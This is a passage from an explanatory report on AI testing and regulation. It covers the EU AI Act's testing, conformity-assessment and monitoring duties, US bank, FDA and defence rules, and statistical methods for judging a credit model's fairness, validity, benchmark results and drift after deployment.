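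Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Annex IV requires this documentation to cover, among other things, the system's general logic and main design choices, the data, the test procedures, the metrics and any potentially discriminatory effects. It must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. If the lender could read this file, it might learn whether the provider had tested the model on the same loans it used for training. However, the provider owes the full documentation to authorities and outside assessors, not to customers. Smaller companies can provide the documentation in a simplified form.

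Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace problems later. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For credit scoring, a suitable period must be longer, because a lender that deleted its logs after six months would lose the model's estimates before it knew which borrowers had defaulted.

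Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups. The system must also be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features of the system that provide information relevant to explaining its output.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, and override or stop it. Together with Article 13, this comes close to requiring explanations for deployers. But neither article sets a test of fidelity. A chart that attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts might help a loan officer feel that she understands the output, even if her address caused it.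 (Article 86 deals separately with what an affected person can demand.)

*Article 15*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The Act gives no percentages, which would be hard to set in a law that covers both exam marking and robot surgery, but the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks. The security rules include protection against people who corrupt the training data or craft inputs to make the model fail.

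The lender has its own duties as deployer. Article 27 requires organisations that use AI for credit scoring to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, including who might suffer harm and how the organisation would respond. Articles 72 and 73 also require monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents after release.

### Who performs the conformity assessment

A high-risk system must be found to meet these requirements before it goes on the EU market. Under Article 43, the provider makes this assessment itself for most of the uses in Annex III. The company that built the credit model would check its own quality management system, compare its own documentation with the law, and sign a declaration that the system complies.

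Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition, can involve an outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body. The provider can still do the assessment itself if it applies harmonised standards in full. The Commission requests these technical standards from European standards organisations. If the standards don't exist, or the provider doesn't apply them in full, it needs a notified body.

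AI in products under Annex I follows the procedure in the relevant product law, so the notified body that examines a medical device also examines its AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess itself if it follows the standards for that product. The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendments that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI, but only if it also applies harmonised standards or official common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Article 46, discussed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), contains an emergency exception that lets an authority permit a system temporarily before the assessment is finished, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life.

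Self-assessment under the Act carries more weight than a voluntary claim to have followed MEASURE, because the provider must keep its evidence for ten years, authorities can ask to see it, and breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the credit model can still go on sale without anyone outside the company having looked at its test results.

### Late rules and missing standards

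The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but less than a month before then, the EU adopted amendments postponing them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. For machinery, the Commission will instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

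Missing standards were one of the main reasons. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, one standard had appeared by then and the rest were still in development. The finished standard covers how a provider manages quality in its organisation and doesn't specify how accurate a credit model should be.

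Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly give the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU should have reduced the burden instead of postponing it. Her factual claim largely holds for testing, because the duties in Articles 9 to 15 are much the same as before. People who think those duties are reasonable object instead that applicants will wait another sixteen months for them to take effect.

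The rules will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union explains that one lawful sale exempts later copies of the same type and model. If the provider sells its credit model to one lender in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others for years under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged when they ought to rebuild it.

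### Banks

US banks were testing models long before most of them used machine learning. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. Misuse would include the lender's plan to use its first credit model on first-time borrowers.

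SR 11-7 divides validation into three parts. The bank evaluates whether the model's design is conceptually sound, including the evidence behind its assumptions and choice of variables. It monitors the model in use, to check that it works as intended and to compare it with alternatives. And it analyses outcomes by comparing predictions with what happened, for example by counting how many borrowers defaulted at each level of estimated risk. (This is broader than validation in NIST's sense, since it includes some verification.)

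The guidance bases all of this on a principle it calls "effective challenge", which means that people who know enough to find a model's faults, and have no stake in its success, should examine it critically and have enough influence to get it changed. The reviewer of a federal impact assessment has the expertise and independence, at least in theory, but M-25-21 doesn't guarantee the influence. Under SR 11-7, banks should also validate models they buy. They should ask the vendor for test results and, if the vendor keeps the model's workings secret, rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs respond.

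The guidance expects a bank to understand why a model should work, which is harder with a large neural network than with a regression, but it doesn't require an explanation of each output. Credit law separately requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

None of this has the force of law. In 2021 the banking agencies adopted a rule confirming that they don't take enforcement action over a breach of guidance alone, though they can act against unsafe practices that the guidance describes. The agencies have also been loosening their approach. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they need not validate every model annually and could fit the work to their size and risks. The 2011 letter describes thorough model validation well, but supervisors may no longer apply every detail of it.

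### Medical devices and weapons

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a company from selling a medical device in the United States, so its expectations carry more weight than those of most regulators. For the riskiest devices, the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most AI devices instead take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This evidence is partly comparative, so it is less reassuring when the comparator is weak.

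In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices test them on data independent of the training data, report how uncertain the results are, and break the results down by characteristics such as age and sex. It also asked for evidence about how people use the device, since a doctor who misreads a correct output can still harm a patient. These recommendations aren't binding, but a maker that doesn't follow them has to persuade the FDA some other way.

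AI devices often change after approval, and in 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise planned changes in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the effects might be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For instance, a company could retrain a scan-reading tool on images from new hospitals, provided the new version passes the tests in the plan.

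Under a 2016 law, some software that gives recommendations to doctors isn't a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, but companies that make other recommendation software may be able to offer an explanation instead of test results. This is reasonable if the doctor has the time and knowledge to check the recommendation and the stated basis is what actually produced it, because otherwise neither testing nor the doctor's review protects the patient.

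Military AI mostly falls outside these rules. M-25-21 excludes national security systems and refers agencies instead to policies such as Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The directive's 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, to reduce the chance that a weapon attacks an unintended target. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. Outsiders can check very little of this. The department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI, and GAO had to choose its examples from a classified list of more than 200 activities.

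### The requirements compared

| Who is bound | What they must show about performance | What they must show about harm | Who checks | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Tests before deployment that reflect real-world outcomes, then monitoring | An assessment of effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | The agency, which answers to OMB | Encouraged |
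| Providers of most Annex III systems in the EU, from December 2027 | Results against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Acceptable remaining risk to health, safety and rights; checks for bias in the data | The provider, with later checks by authorities | Required in part, since deployers must be able to interpret outputs |
| Providers of biometric systems in the EU, from December 2027 | As for other Annex III systems | As for other Annex III systems | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies harmonised standards | Required in part |
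| Makers of most Annex I products with high-risk AI in the EU, from August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements and those of the product law | The AI Act's requirements and those of the product law | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | Required in part |
| US banks, under guidance without the force of law | Sound design, monitoring, and predictions that match outcomes | The consequences of wrong or misused models | Independent staff, then bank supervisors | Encouraged for the model as a whole; credit law requires reasons for refusals |
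| Makers of AI medical devices in the US | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device | Risks to patients; the FDA recommends results by group | The FDA | Encouraged; a condition for exempting some software |
| The US Defense Department, for autonomous weapons | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt | A low chance of unintended attacks | Officials within the department | Required in part, since operators must understand the controls |

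## How do test results show that a system works and whom it harms?

Nearly all of these frameworks and rules call for test results, but very few set a pass mark. Somebody still has to decide from the results whether the system works well enough, and for whom.

Suppose the lender wants firmer figures than it got from its trial with 1,100 applicants. It makes small loans to 10,000 new applicants regardless of the model's estimates, and 8,900 of them repay. The model would have refused 615 of those 8,900, or 6.9%. The lender had decided beforehand to accept up to 8%, so it is satisfied until an analyst splits the borrowers into two groups, A and B. (These could be ethnic groups, age groups or any others that the lender has reason to compare.)

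| | Borrowers who repaid | Model would have refused | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7,200 | 360 | 5.0% | 4.5–5.5% |
| Group B | 1,700 | 255 | 15.0% | 13.3–16.7% |
| Everyone | 8,900 | 615 | 6.9% | 6.4–7.4% |

Good borrowers in group B are three times as likely to be turned down. The overall rate hides this because it is a weighted average, and 81% of the borrowers who repaid are in group A:

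0.81 × 5% + 0.19 × 15% ≈ 6.9%

A smaller group would affect the average even less. If only 2% of these borrowers were in group B, the model could wrongly refuse 15% of them and the overall rate would still be 5.2%. In the lender's trial, the model would have refused 255 people in group B who went on to repay, compared with 85 at group A's rate.

### How certain the numbers are

The last column of the table allows for luck in who happened to apply. The usual formula for a 95% interval is:

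rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of people)

For group B this gives 15% ± 1.7 percentage points. If the lender repeated the trial many times with new applicants from the same population, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The same approach puts the difference between the groups at between 8.2 and 11.8 points, so luck is a very poor explanation for it. (Finding the cause inside the model is a separate job.)

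Group B's interval is wider mostly because the group is smaller, and halving the width would take four times as many people. In the lender's earlier trial, the model would have refused 20 of the 100 self-employed people who repaid, which gives an interval of roughly 12% to 28%. With only 20 people and three wrongful refusals, the rate would again be 15%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 38% (using an exact method, since the formula above is unreliable for numbers this small). That range includes group A's 5%. A lender could then truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" between the groups when it had tested too few people to tell. An auditor who reads this should ask how large a gap the test could have detected.

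Testing many groups raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If an analyst makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that the model treats identically, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Harm can also be measured in ways other than counting wrongful refusals, and these measures can conflict. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about two reasonable demands. The first is that a 13% estimate should mean a 13% chance of default in both groups. The second is that people who repay should receive the same average estimate in both groups, and that people who default should also receive the same average estimate in both groups. When the groups default at different rates, no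 model can generally meet both demands unless it predicts perfectly. So if more people in group B default, accurate estimates will probably push more of its good borrowers over the 10% limit. The proof doesn't make this gap acceptable, but the lender has to choose a standard and defend it, because no single metric is enough to establish that the model is fair.

### Three kinds of validity

A 95% interval only accounts for random sampling error. The lender could get a very narrow interval from a test that measured the wrong thing or the wrong people. Researchers often sort these problems into three kinds of validity. Construct validity, discussed under MEASURE 2.5, is whether a measurement captures what it stands in for. Internal validity is whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting where it was collected. External validity is whether the finding holds for other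 people, places and times.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a paper in *Science* documenting a serious failure of construct validity. US hospitals were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for an extra-care programme meant for people with the most complex health needs. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer's team obtained the scores of about 44,000 White and 6,000 Black patients at one academic hospital. They compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with separate signs of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions.

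The algorithm predicted costs well, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm ranked them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. The study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

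*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of construct validity would have cleared this algorithm, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That check would have been fine if the hospitals had wanted to find heavy users of care, but they wanted to find people who needed care. Comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness is an ordinary way to test for that, and it is how Obermeyer's team found the problem.

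Some proxies are better than this. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and ophthalmologists can label the photographs, so there are good reasons to think the software measures the right thing.

As an example of a failure of internal validity, suppose the lender's analysts find that each house move in the past five years is associated with a default risk 4 percentage points higher. Managers conclude that people who move a lot are careless with money. However, the analysts have left out job losses. When they compare people who have lost the same number of jobs, each move adds only 1 point, while each job loss adds 6. People average 0.5 more job losses for each extra move, so the original comparison attributed 1 + (6 × 0.5) = 4 points to each move. Statisticians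 call this omitted-variable bias. The 4-point figure is still useful for prediction, because people who move more also tend to have lost more jobs. But it doesn't support the managers' conclusion, and an applicant who avoided moving to reduce her risk would reduce it much less than she expected.

The lender's first model lacked external validity, since it ranked 84% of pairs correctly among established borrowers but 53% among first-time borrowers. John Zech and colleagues (2018), cited by Mukundan and colleagues, found a similar problem in medicine. Models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays performed unevenly across hospitals and could exploit information specific to each hospital. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, a model can score well partly by recognising where the X-ray came from. When developers randomly split a single dataset into training and test data,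 as they often do, both parts contain the same clue, so the test can't show that the model relies on it.

### The borrowers nobody observed

Outside its trials, the lender learns only whether the people it accepted repay. Suppose that in a normal year it accepts 8,000 applicants and refuses 2,000. Of those it accepts, 320 default, so it can report that 96% repaid. Its records would be the same whether 1,200 of the people it refused would have defaulted, meaning it turned away 800 good customers, or only 300 would have, meaning it turned away 1,700.

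Mukundan and colleagues describe this problem in hiring, where an employer mostly sees the performance of the people it hired. They also give the general reason why more records of the same kind don't help. Let *o* be everything the lender observes and *z* be something it doesn't, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Then:

P(*o*, *z*) = P(*o*) × P(*z* given *o*)

Unlimited records would let a lender calculate P(*o*) exactly, but it would still need an assumption or a new kind of evidence to learn anything about P(*z* given *o*). A common assumption is that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with similar figures. This is doubtful if loan officers refused people for reasons missing from the database.

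The most direct new evidence comes from lending to a random sample of the people the model would refuse, as the lender did in its trials. If the lender earns $50 on a repaid loan and loses $450 on a default, it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. More than 10% of this sample should default if the model is any good, so the lender should expect to lose money on it.

Sometimes the lender can justify a policy without the missing number. If it has good reason to think that between 15% and 60% of the refused applicants would default, refusing them as a group saves money anywhere in that range. But it still wouldn't know whether it had wrongly refused 800 people or 1,700, and it couldn't compare groups A and B.

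### From a score to a claim about a person

The freelance designer whom the lender refused had an estimated default risk of 13%. Suppose the estimate is well calibrated, so that 13% of people with figures like hers default. A loan officer who reads the estimate might conclude that she is unreliable with money.

Mukundan and colleagues argue that accuracy alone can't justify this kind of claim. In their example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer applies the pattern to one applicant, interprets her low score as a lack of diligence, and rejects her. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. People leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so a model could predict departures very well without measuring diligence. Accurate predictions also wouldn't show that rejecting people with low scores improves hiring.

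They base the duty to provide this evidence on *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They argue that if the law protects people's information because it affects their dignity and autonomy, the law should also protect them from unsupported conclusions drawn from that information. Their argument goes further than the court did. It addresses a real gap, since the designer could correct a wrong figure in her file much more easily than a wrong opinion based on the right figures.

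To put the duty into practice, they propose a Validity Case, a type of assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions. The lender could answer the Validity Case's seven questions roughly as follows.

| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | More than 10% of applicants with figures like these default within a year |
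| Do the observations support that meaning? | Yes for loans of up to a year, but the records don't show why people stopped paying |
| What could undermine the inference? | Missing information, such as recent job losses |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | The 10,000 people in the trial were the lender's own applicants |
| What reliance is justified? | Advice to loan officers; automatic refusals are hard to defend while the rate for group B is 15% |
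| Who must answer a challenge? | A named manager who can examine the evidence and reverse a refusal |
| When must reliance change? | When the model or the type of customer changes, or complaints rise |

An assessor then decides what the lender may do. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the lender must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the lender must find more evidence, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the lender can go ahead with that use only. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the lender must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. Suspending a use and reconsidering decisions could be expensive, so the lender has a good reason to check the claim before the use begins, but also a reason not to look hard for problems afterwards.

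### Is a good forecast enough?

The lender might reply that it needs only a good forecast of how many people like the designer repay, not a judgment of her character. Insurers similarly charge young drivers more without working out what makes each of them a risk.

Mukundan and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that an association can be useful for forecasting even if it isn't causal, just as a symptom can help a doctor diagnose the disease that causes it. They also agree that an institution doesn't always need a single established explanation before it acts. So the reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a lender must understand why people default before it can refuse a loan.

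Most of the table still applies to the lender. A forecast has to predict the right outcome for the right people, and the hospitals' algorithm predicted the wrong outcome well. Even a good forecast doesn't show that refusing the loan is the best response. The designer might have been a safe borrower for a smaller loan, and only a comparison of lending policies could show that.

There is also a moral objection that the designer's chances depend on how strangers behaved. I don't think this objection can be aimed only at software, because a loan officer with twenty years of experience also judges her by what earlier customers did. Mukundan and colleagues say that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny, and they want applicants to be able to present evidence about their own circumstances. A lender that stuck to its forecast, tested it on the right people and allowed such appeals would meet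 most of their demands. They acknowledge that the Validity Case still needs testing and that a completed template provides no assurance.

### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

A credit model performs one task, so the lender can at least wait and see who repays. A language model may perform many, such as writing code and answering medical questions, so evaluators mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, often scored automatically.

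In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the ability they care about or is only a proxy for it. It also recommends that they report uncertainty and claim no more than the test covered. By this account, benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

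Construct validity is harder to establish here because the claims are broad. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) uses the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A high score shows that a model can solve olympiad problems, but before calling this "reasoning", an evaluator should check whether the problems cover enough of what people mean by the word and whether the score predicts success on other reasoning tasks. The same goes for safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

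Contamination is a more basic problem. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in some field, but 30% of the test questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. A model with internet access during the test may also look up the answers. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of public institutes, builds on AI 800-2 and suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST is trying this in a programme that grades models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. When the questions are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes and have to trust whoever wrote them.

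Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five runs of each task. Two AI agents could both score 70% but differ in reliability. If one always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, its user can learn which tasks not to give it. If the other has a 70% chance on every task, it will succeed five times out of five on only about 17% of them. An average score can't distinguish between these agents. The researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy in models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may be more consistent, but a deployer has to run the tests more than once to find out.

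Repeated runs can make a result look more certain than it is. If a model answers 200 questions five times each and gets 70% right, treating these as 1,000 separate answers gives an interval of ±2.8 points. But if it gets the same questions right every time, the repeats add no information and the correct interval is about ±6.4 points. In another report, AI 800-3, NIST uses statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs, and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

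None of this shows whom a model harms. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) used the draft guidance to test whether language models that recommended homes to buyers steered them by race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed, NFHA objects that a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody made detecting it an objective. NFHA asks for results broken down by protected group, and for tests that compare a model's answers to requests that differ only in the person's group. This seems right, although evaluators need to repeat each request many times because two answers from the same model can differ by chance. NFHA also found that automatic scoring missed fabricated information that people caught when they read the raw data.

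### When people use the model

A model can also do well when tested alone but badly when people use it. Mukundan and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when the researchers tested them alone. But people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using its usual resources, and were not significantly better or worse at choosing what to do. Some users left out important information, some models misinterpreted their messages, and some users didn't follow good advice. Newer models might produce better questions, but a benchmark that supplies every symptom in the first message wouldn't test this.

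In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026), who both worked on the plan for NIST's ARIA pilot, want to make this sort of evidence routine. They use "user entropy" to mean the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool, and argue that most evaluations treat it as noise. Their proposed Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) would measure it in a testing sandbox. Thousands of remote participants would attempt realistic tasks with a commercial AI system and report what they did, including when they gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same scenarios, so evaluators could compare the system's performance in controlled conditions with what happened when people used it. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into indicators such as how much rework a tool creates, and for which groups.

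If the lender wanted a chatbot to help applicants fill in its forms, the scripted sessions might show that it handles 95% of cases correctly. The panel might show that people with limited English abandon it halfway through. Those people wouldn't appear in the lender's repayment data or its refusals, because they wouldn't have finished applying.

FRAME is still developing this infrastructure. To protect participants, the sandbox uses substitute tasks for high-stakes risks. This limits the validity of its results, because someone filling in a practice form doesn't need the money and may behave differently from a real applicant. The results would probably still predict real use better than a benchmark score does, but the lender would also have to watch what its own applicants do.

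## What must be checked after a system is in use?

The lender's trial of 10,000 applicants took place in a single year. Next year's applicants may be different, the economy may have changed, and the provider may have replaced the model. Engineers use the word drift for changes over time in a system's inputs, in the outcomes or in the relation between them. Any of these changes can make an earlier test result obsolete.

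### Why test results expire

Suppose the lender starts advertising to students. More of its applicants now have low incomes and short credit histories, but someone with a given set of figures is as likely to default as before. Only the mix of inputs has changed. The model may still predict accurately, or it may do badly because its training data included very few such applicants.

Suppose a large local employer is about to close. Applications look much the same as last year because people apply while they still have a job, but 12% of applicants with an estimated default risk of 6% go on to default. The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and the change can't be detected from the applications alone.

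People also adapt to a system. If applicants learn that a long stay at one address lowers their estimate, some will give their parents' address, and the input will no longer mean what it did in the training data. Staff behavior changes too. A loan officer who checks the model's advice carefully in January may be accepting whatever it recommends by June.

Updates also need to be checked. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists rapid vendor releases among the obstacles to monitoring. An announced update is fairly easy to handle, because the lender can run its old tests on the new version before switching. But if the provider silently changes a model that customers reach over the internet, the lender may find out only when the answers change.

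### What the frameworks and rules require

Under MEASURE 2.4, the Playbook entry on monitoring, NIST suggests comparing live results with earlier tests, setting up alerts for unusual inputs or outputs, and checking outputs against true outcomes as they become known. It also suggests having people review how the system handles unexpected data and warn users when its outputs may be unreliable.

NIST's list of methods includes the control limit, a boundary that a number should rarely cross by chance. The lender gets about 200 applications a week and normally refuses 20% of them. Three standard errors come to 3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 8.5 percentage points, so the weekly rate would fall outside 11.5% to 28.5% by chance in only roughly one week in 370. If the true rate rose to 35%, the weekly rate would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first week. But a lender that watched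 20 such numbers would get about three false alarms a year, which someone would need time to investigate.

Somebody also has to decide what happens after an alarm. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on responding to risks, gives four options: avoid the risk, accept it, reduce it or transfer it. The lender could, respectively, switch the model off, keep using it, send borderline cases to a loan officer, or make the provider pay for losses under the contract. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan with more definite rules. Reviewers check the model every quarter, and validate it again if the frequency of the condition shifts by more than 10% or the model ranks fewer than 72% of pairs of patients correctly. Those thresholds wouldn't suit every model, but setting some in advance makes it harder to excuse poor results later.

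MEASURE 2.4 is voluntary, although M-25-21 makes monitoring compulsory for federal agencies' high-impact AI. In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetimes, following a written plan. But the deployer usually has the data. The company that built the credit model can't see who repaid unless the lender tells it. Deployers must also monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but a lender can still keep most of its repayment records to itself, so a provider that wants them should say so in the contract.

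Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must tell the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

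These deadlines suit an injury caused by a surgical robot better than they suit drift, which may never produce an event with a clear date. If the credit model's wrongful refusals in group B rose gradually from 15% to 25% over two years, each applicant would see only their own refusal. The provider would learn of a possible breach of discrimination law only if somebody counted the wrongful refusals, so reporting under Article 73 depends heavily on how well the provider monitors the system under Article 72.

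When a medical device maker releases a new version under one of the FDA's predetermined change control plans, it documents the change and shows that the version passed the agreed tests. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have set out five joint principles for such plans. The tests need to compare each version with a fixed baseline, because if a plan let each version score up to one point below its predecessor, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without any version failing.

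A plan for updates also does little about unplanned changes, such as a hospital buying a different scanner. Detecting those changes requires monitoring. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites an analysis by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment.

### A stability calculation

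The lender will not know for a year which of this month's borrowers default. Rao and colleagues describe this as a common problem, since true outcomes often arrive late, cost a lot to collect or never arrive at all. If the lender waited for a full count of defaults to find out whether the model had gone wrong, it would process another 10,000 applications in the meantime. So it has to watch things it can measure now, such as the model's estimates.

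Credit analysts often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current distribution of scores with an earlier one. The analyst sorts applicants into bands, calculates the following for each band and adds up the results:

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, "expected" means the share in the earlier period and "actual" means the share now.

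| Estimated risk of default | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4% | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.70) ≈ 0.0535 |
| 4% to 10% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 10% | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) ≈ 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.14 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher one indicates a major shift. An analyst who got 0.14 would therefore investigate. But these limits are only conventions, and they don't account for the number of applicants. With ten bands and 100 new applicants, the PSI would average nearly 0.1 even if nothing had changed.

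The PSI of 0.14 shows that the model's estimates have moved. In this case the model would refuse 35% of applicants instead of 20%, but the PSI doesn't show whether those refusals are right. A recession may have made applicants riskier, in which case the model should refuse more of them. Or a software fault may be recording missing incomes as zero, in which case the lender is turning away 1,500 extra people a year for no good reason. The PSI would be 0.14 either way. It would also be 0.14 for the opposite change, from 35/30/35 to 50/30/20, because the formula is symmetrical. The analyst could narrow down the cause by calculating a PSI for each input, since a fault in the income field would raise the PSI for income but not for the other inputs.

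A PSI of zero isn't very reassuring either. When the local employer was about to close, applicants had the same estimates as before but defaulted twice as often, so the PSI would have stayed near zero. Missed payments would give an earlier warning than defaults, though some borrowers who miss a payment catch up.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Even outcome data that arrive on time can understate a model's accuracy, because staff act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital's model issues alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of these cases. The hospital's records then show only 20 correct alerts, so the model's apparent precision falls from 40% to 20% because the alerts worked. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) demonstrates this effect in simulations.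 A hospital that relied on these figures alone might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

They propose a correction, which for precision amounts to adding the prevented cases back in:

corrected precision = observed precision + (prevented cases ÷ alerts)

In the example, this gives 20% + 20/100 = 40%. The number of cases doctors prevented is hard to know, because nobody observes what would have happened without treatment. To work it out, the hospital needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which it can't get if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. The correction worked well in the simulations, but there the researchers knew the true answer. It covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with one prediction per patient.

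A hospital could avoid having to make this estimate by withholding alerts for a random sample of patients, but that might put those patients at risk, whereas the lender's trials mostly risked money.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors need to treat it early. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. The university's health policy institute (IHPI) gives the background in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

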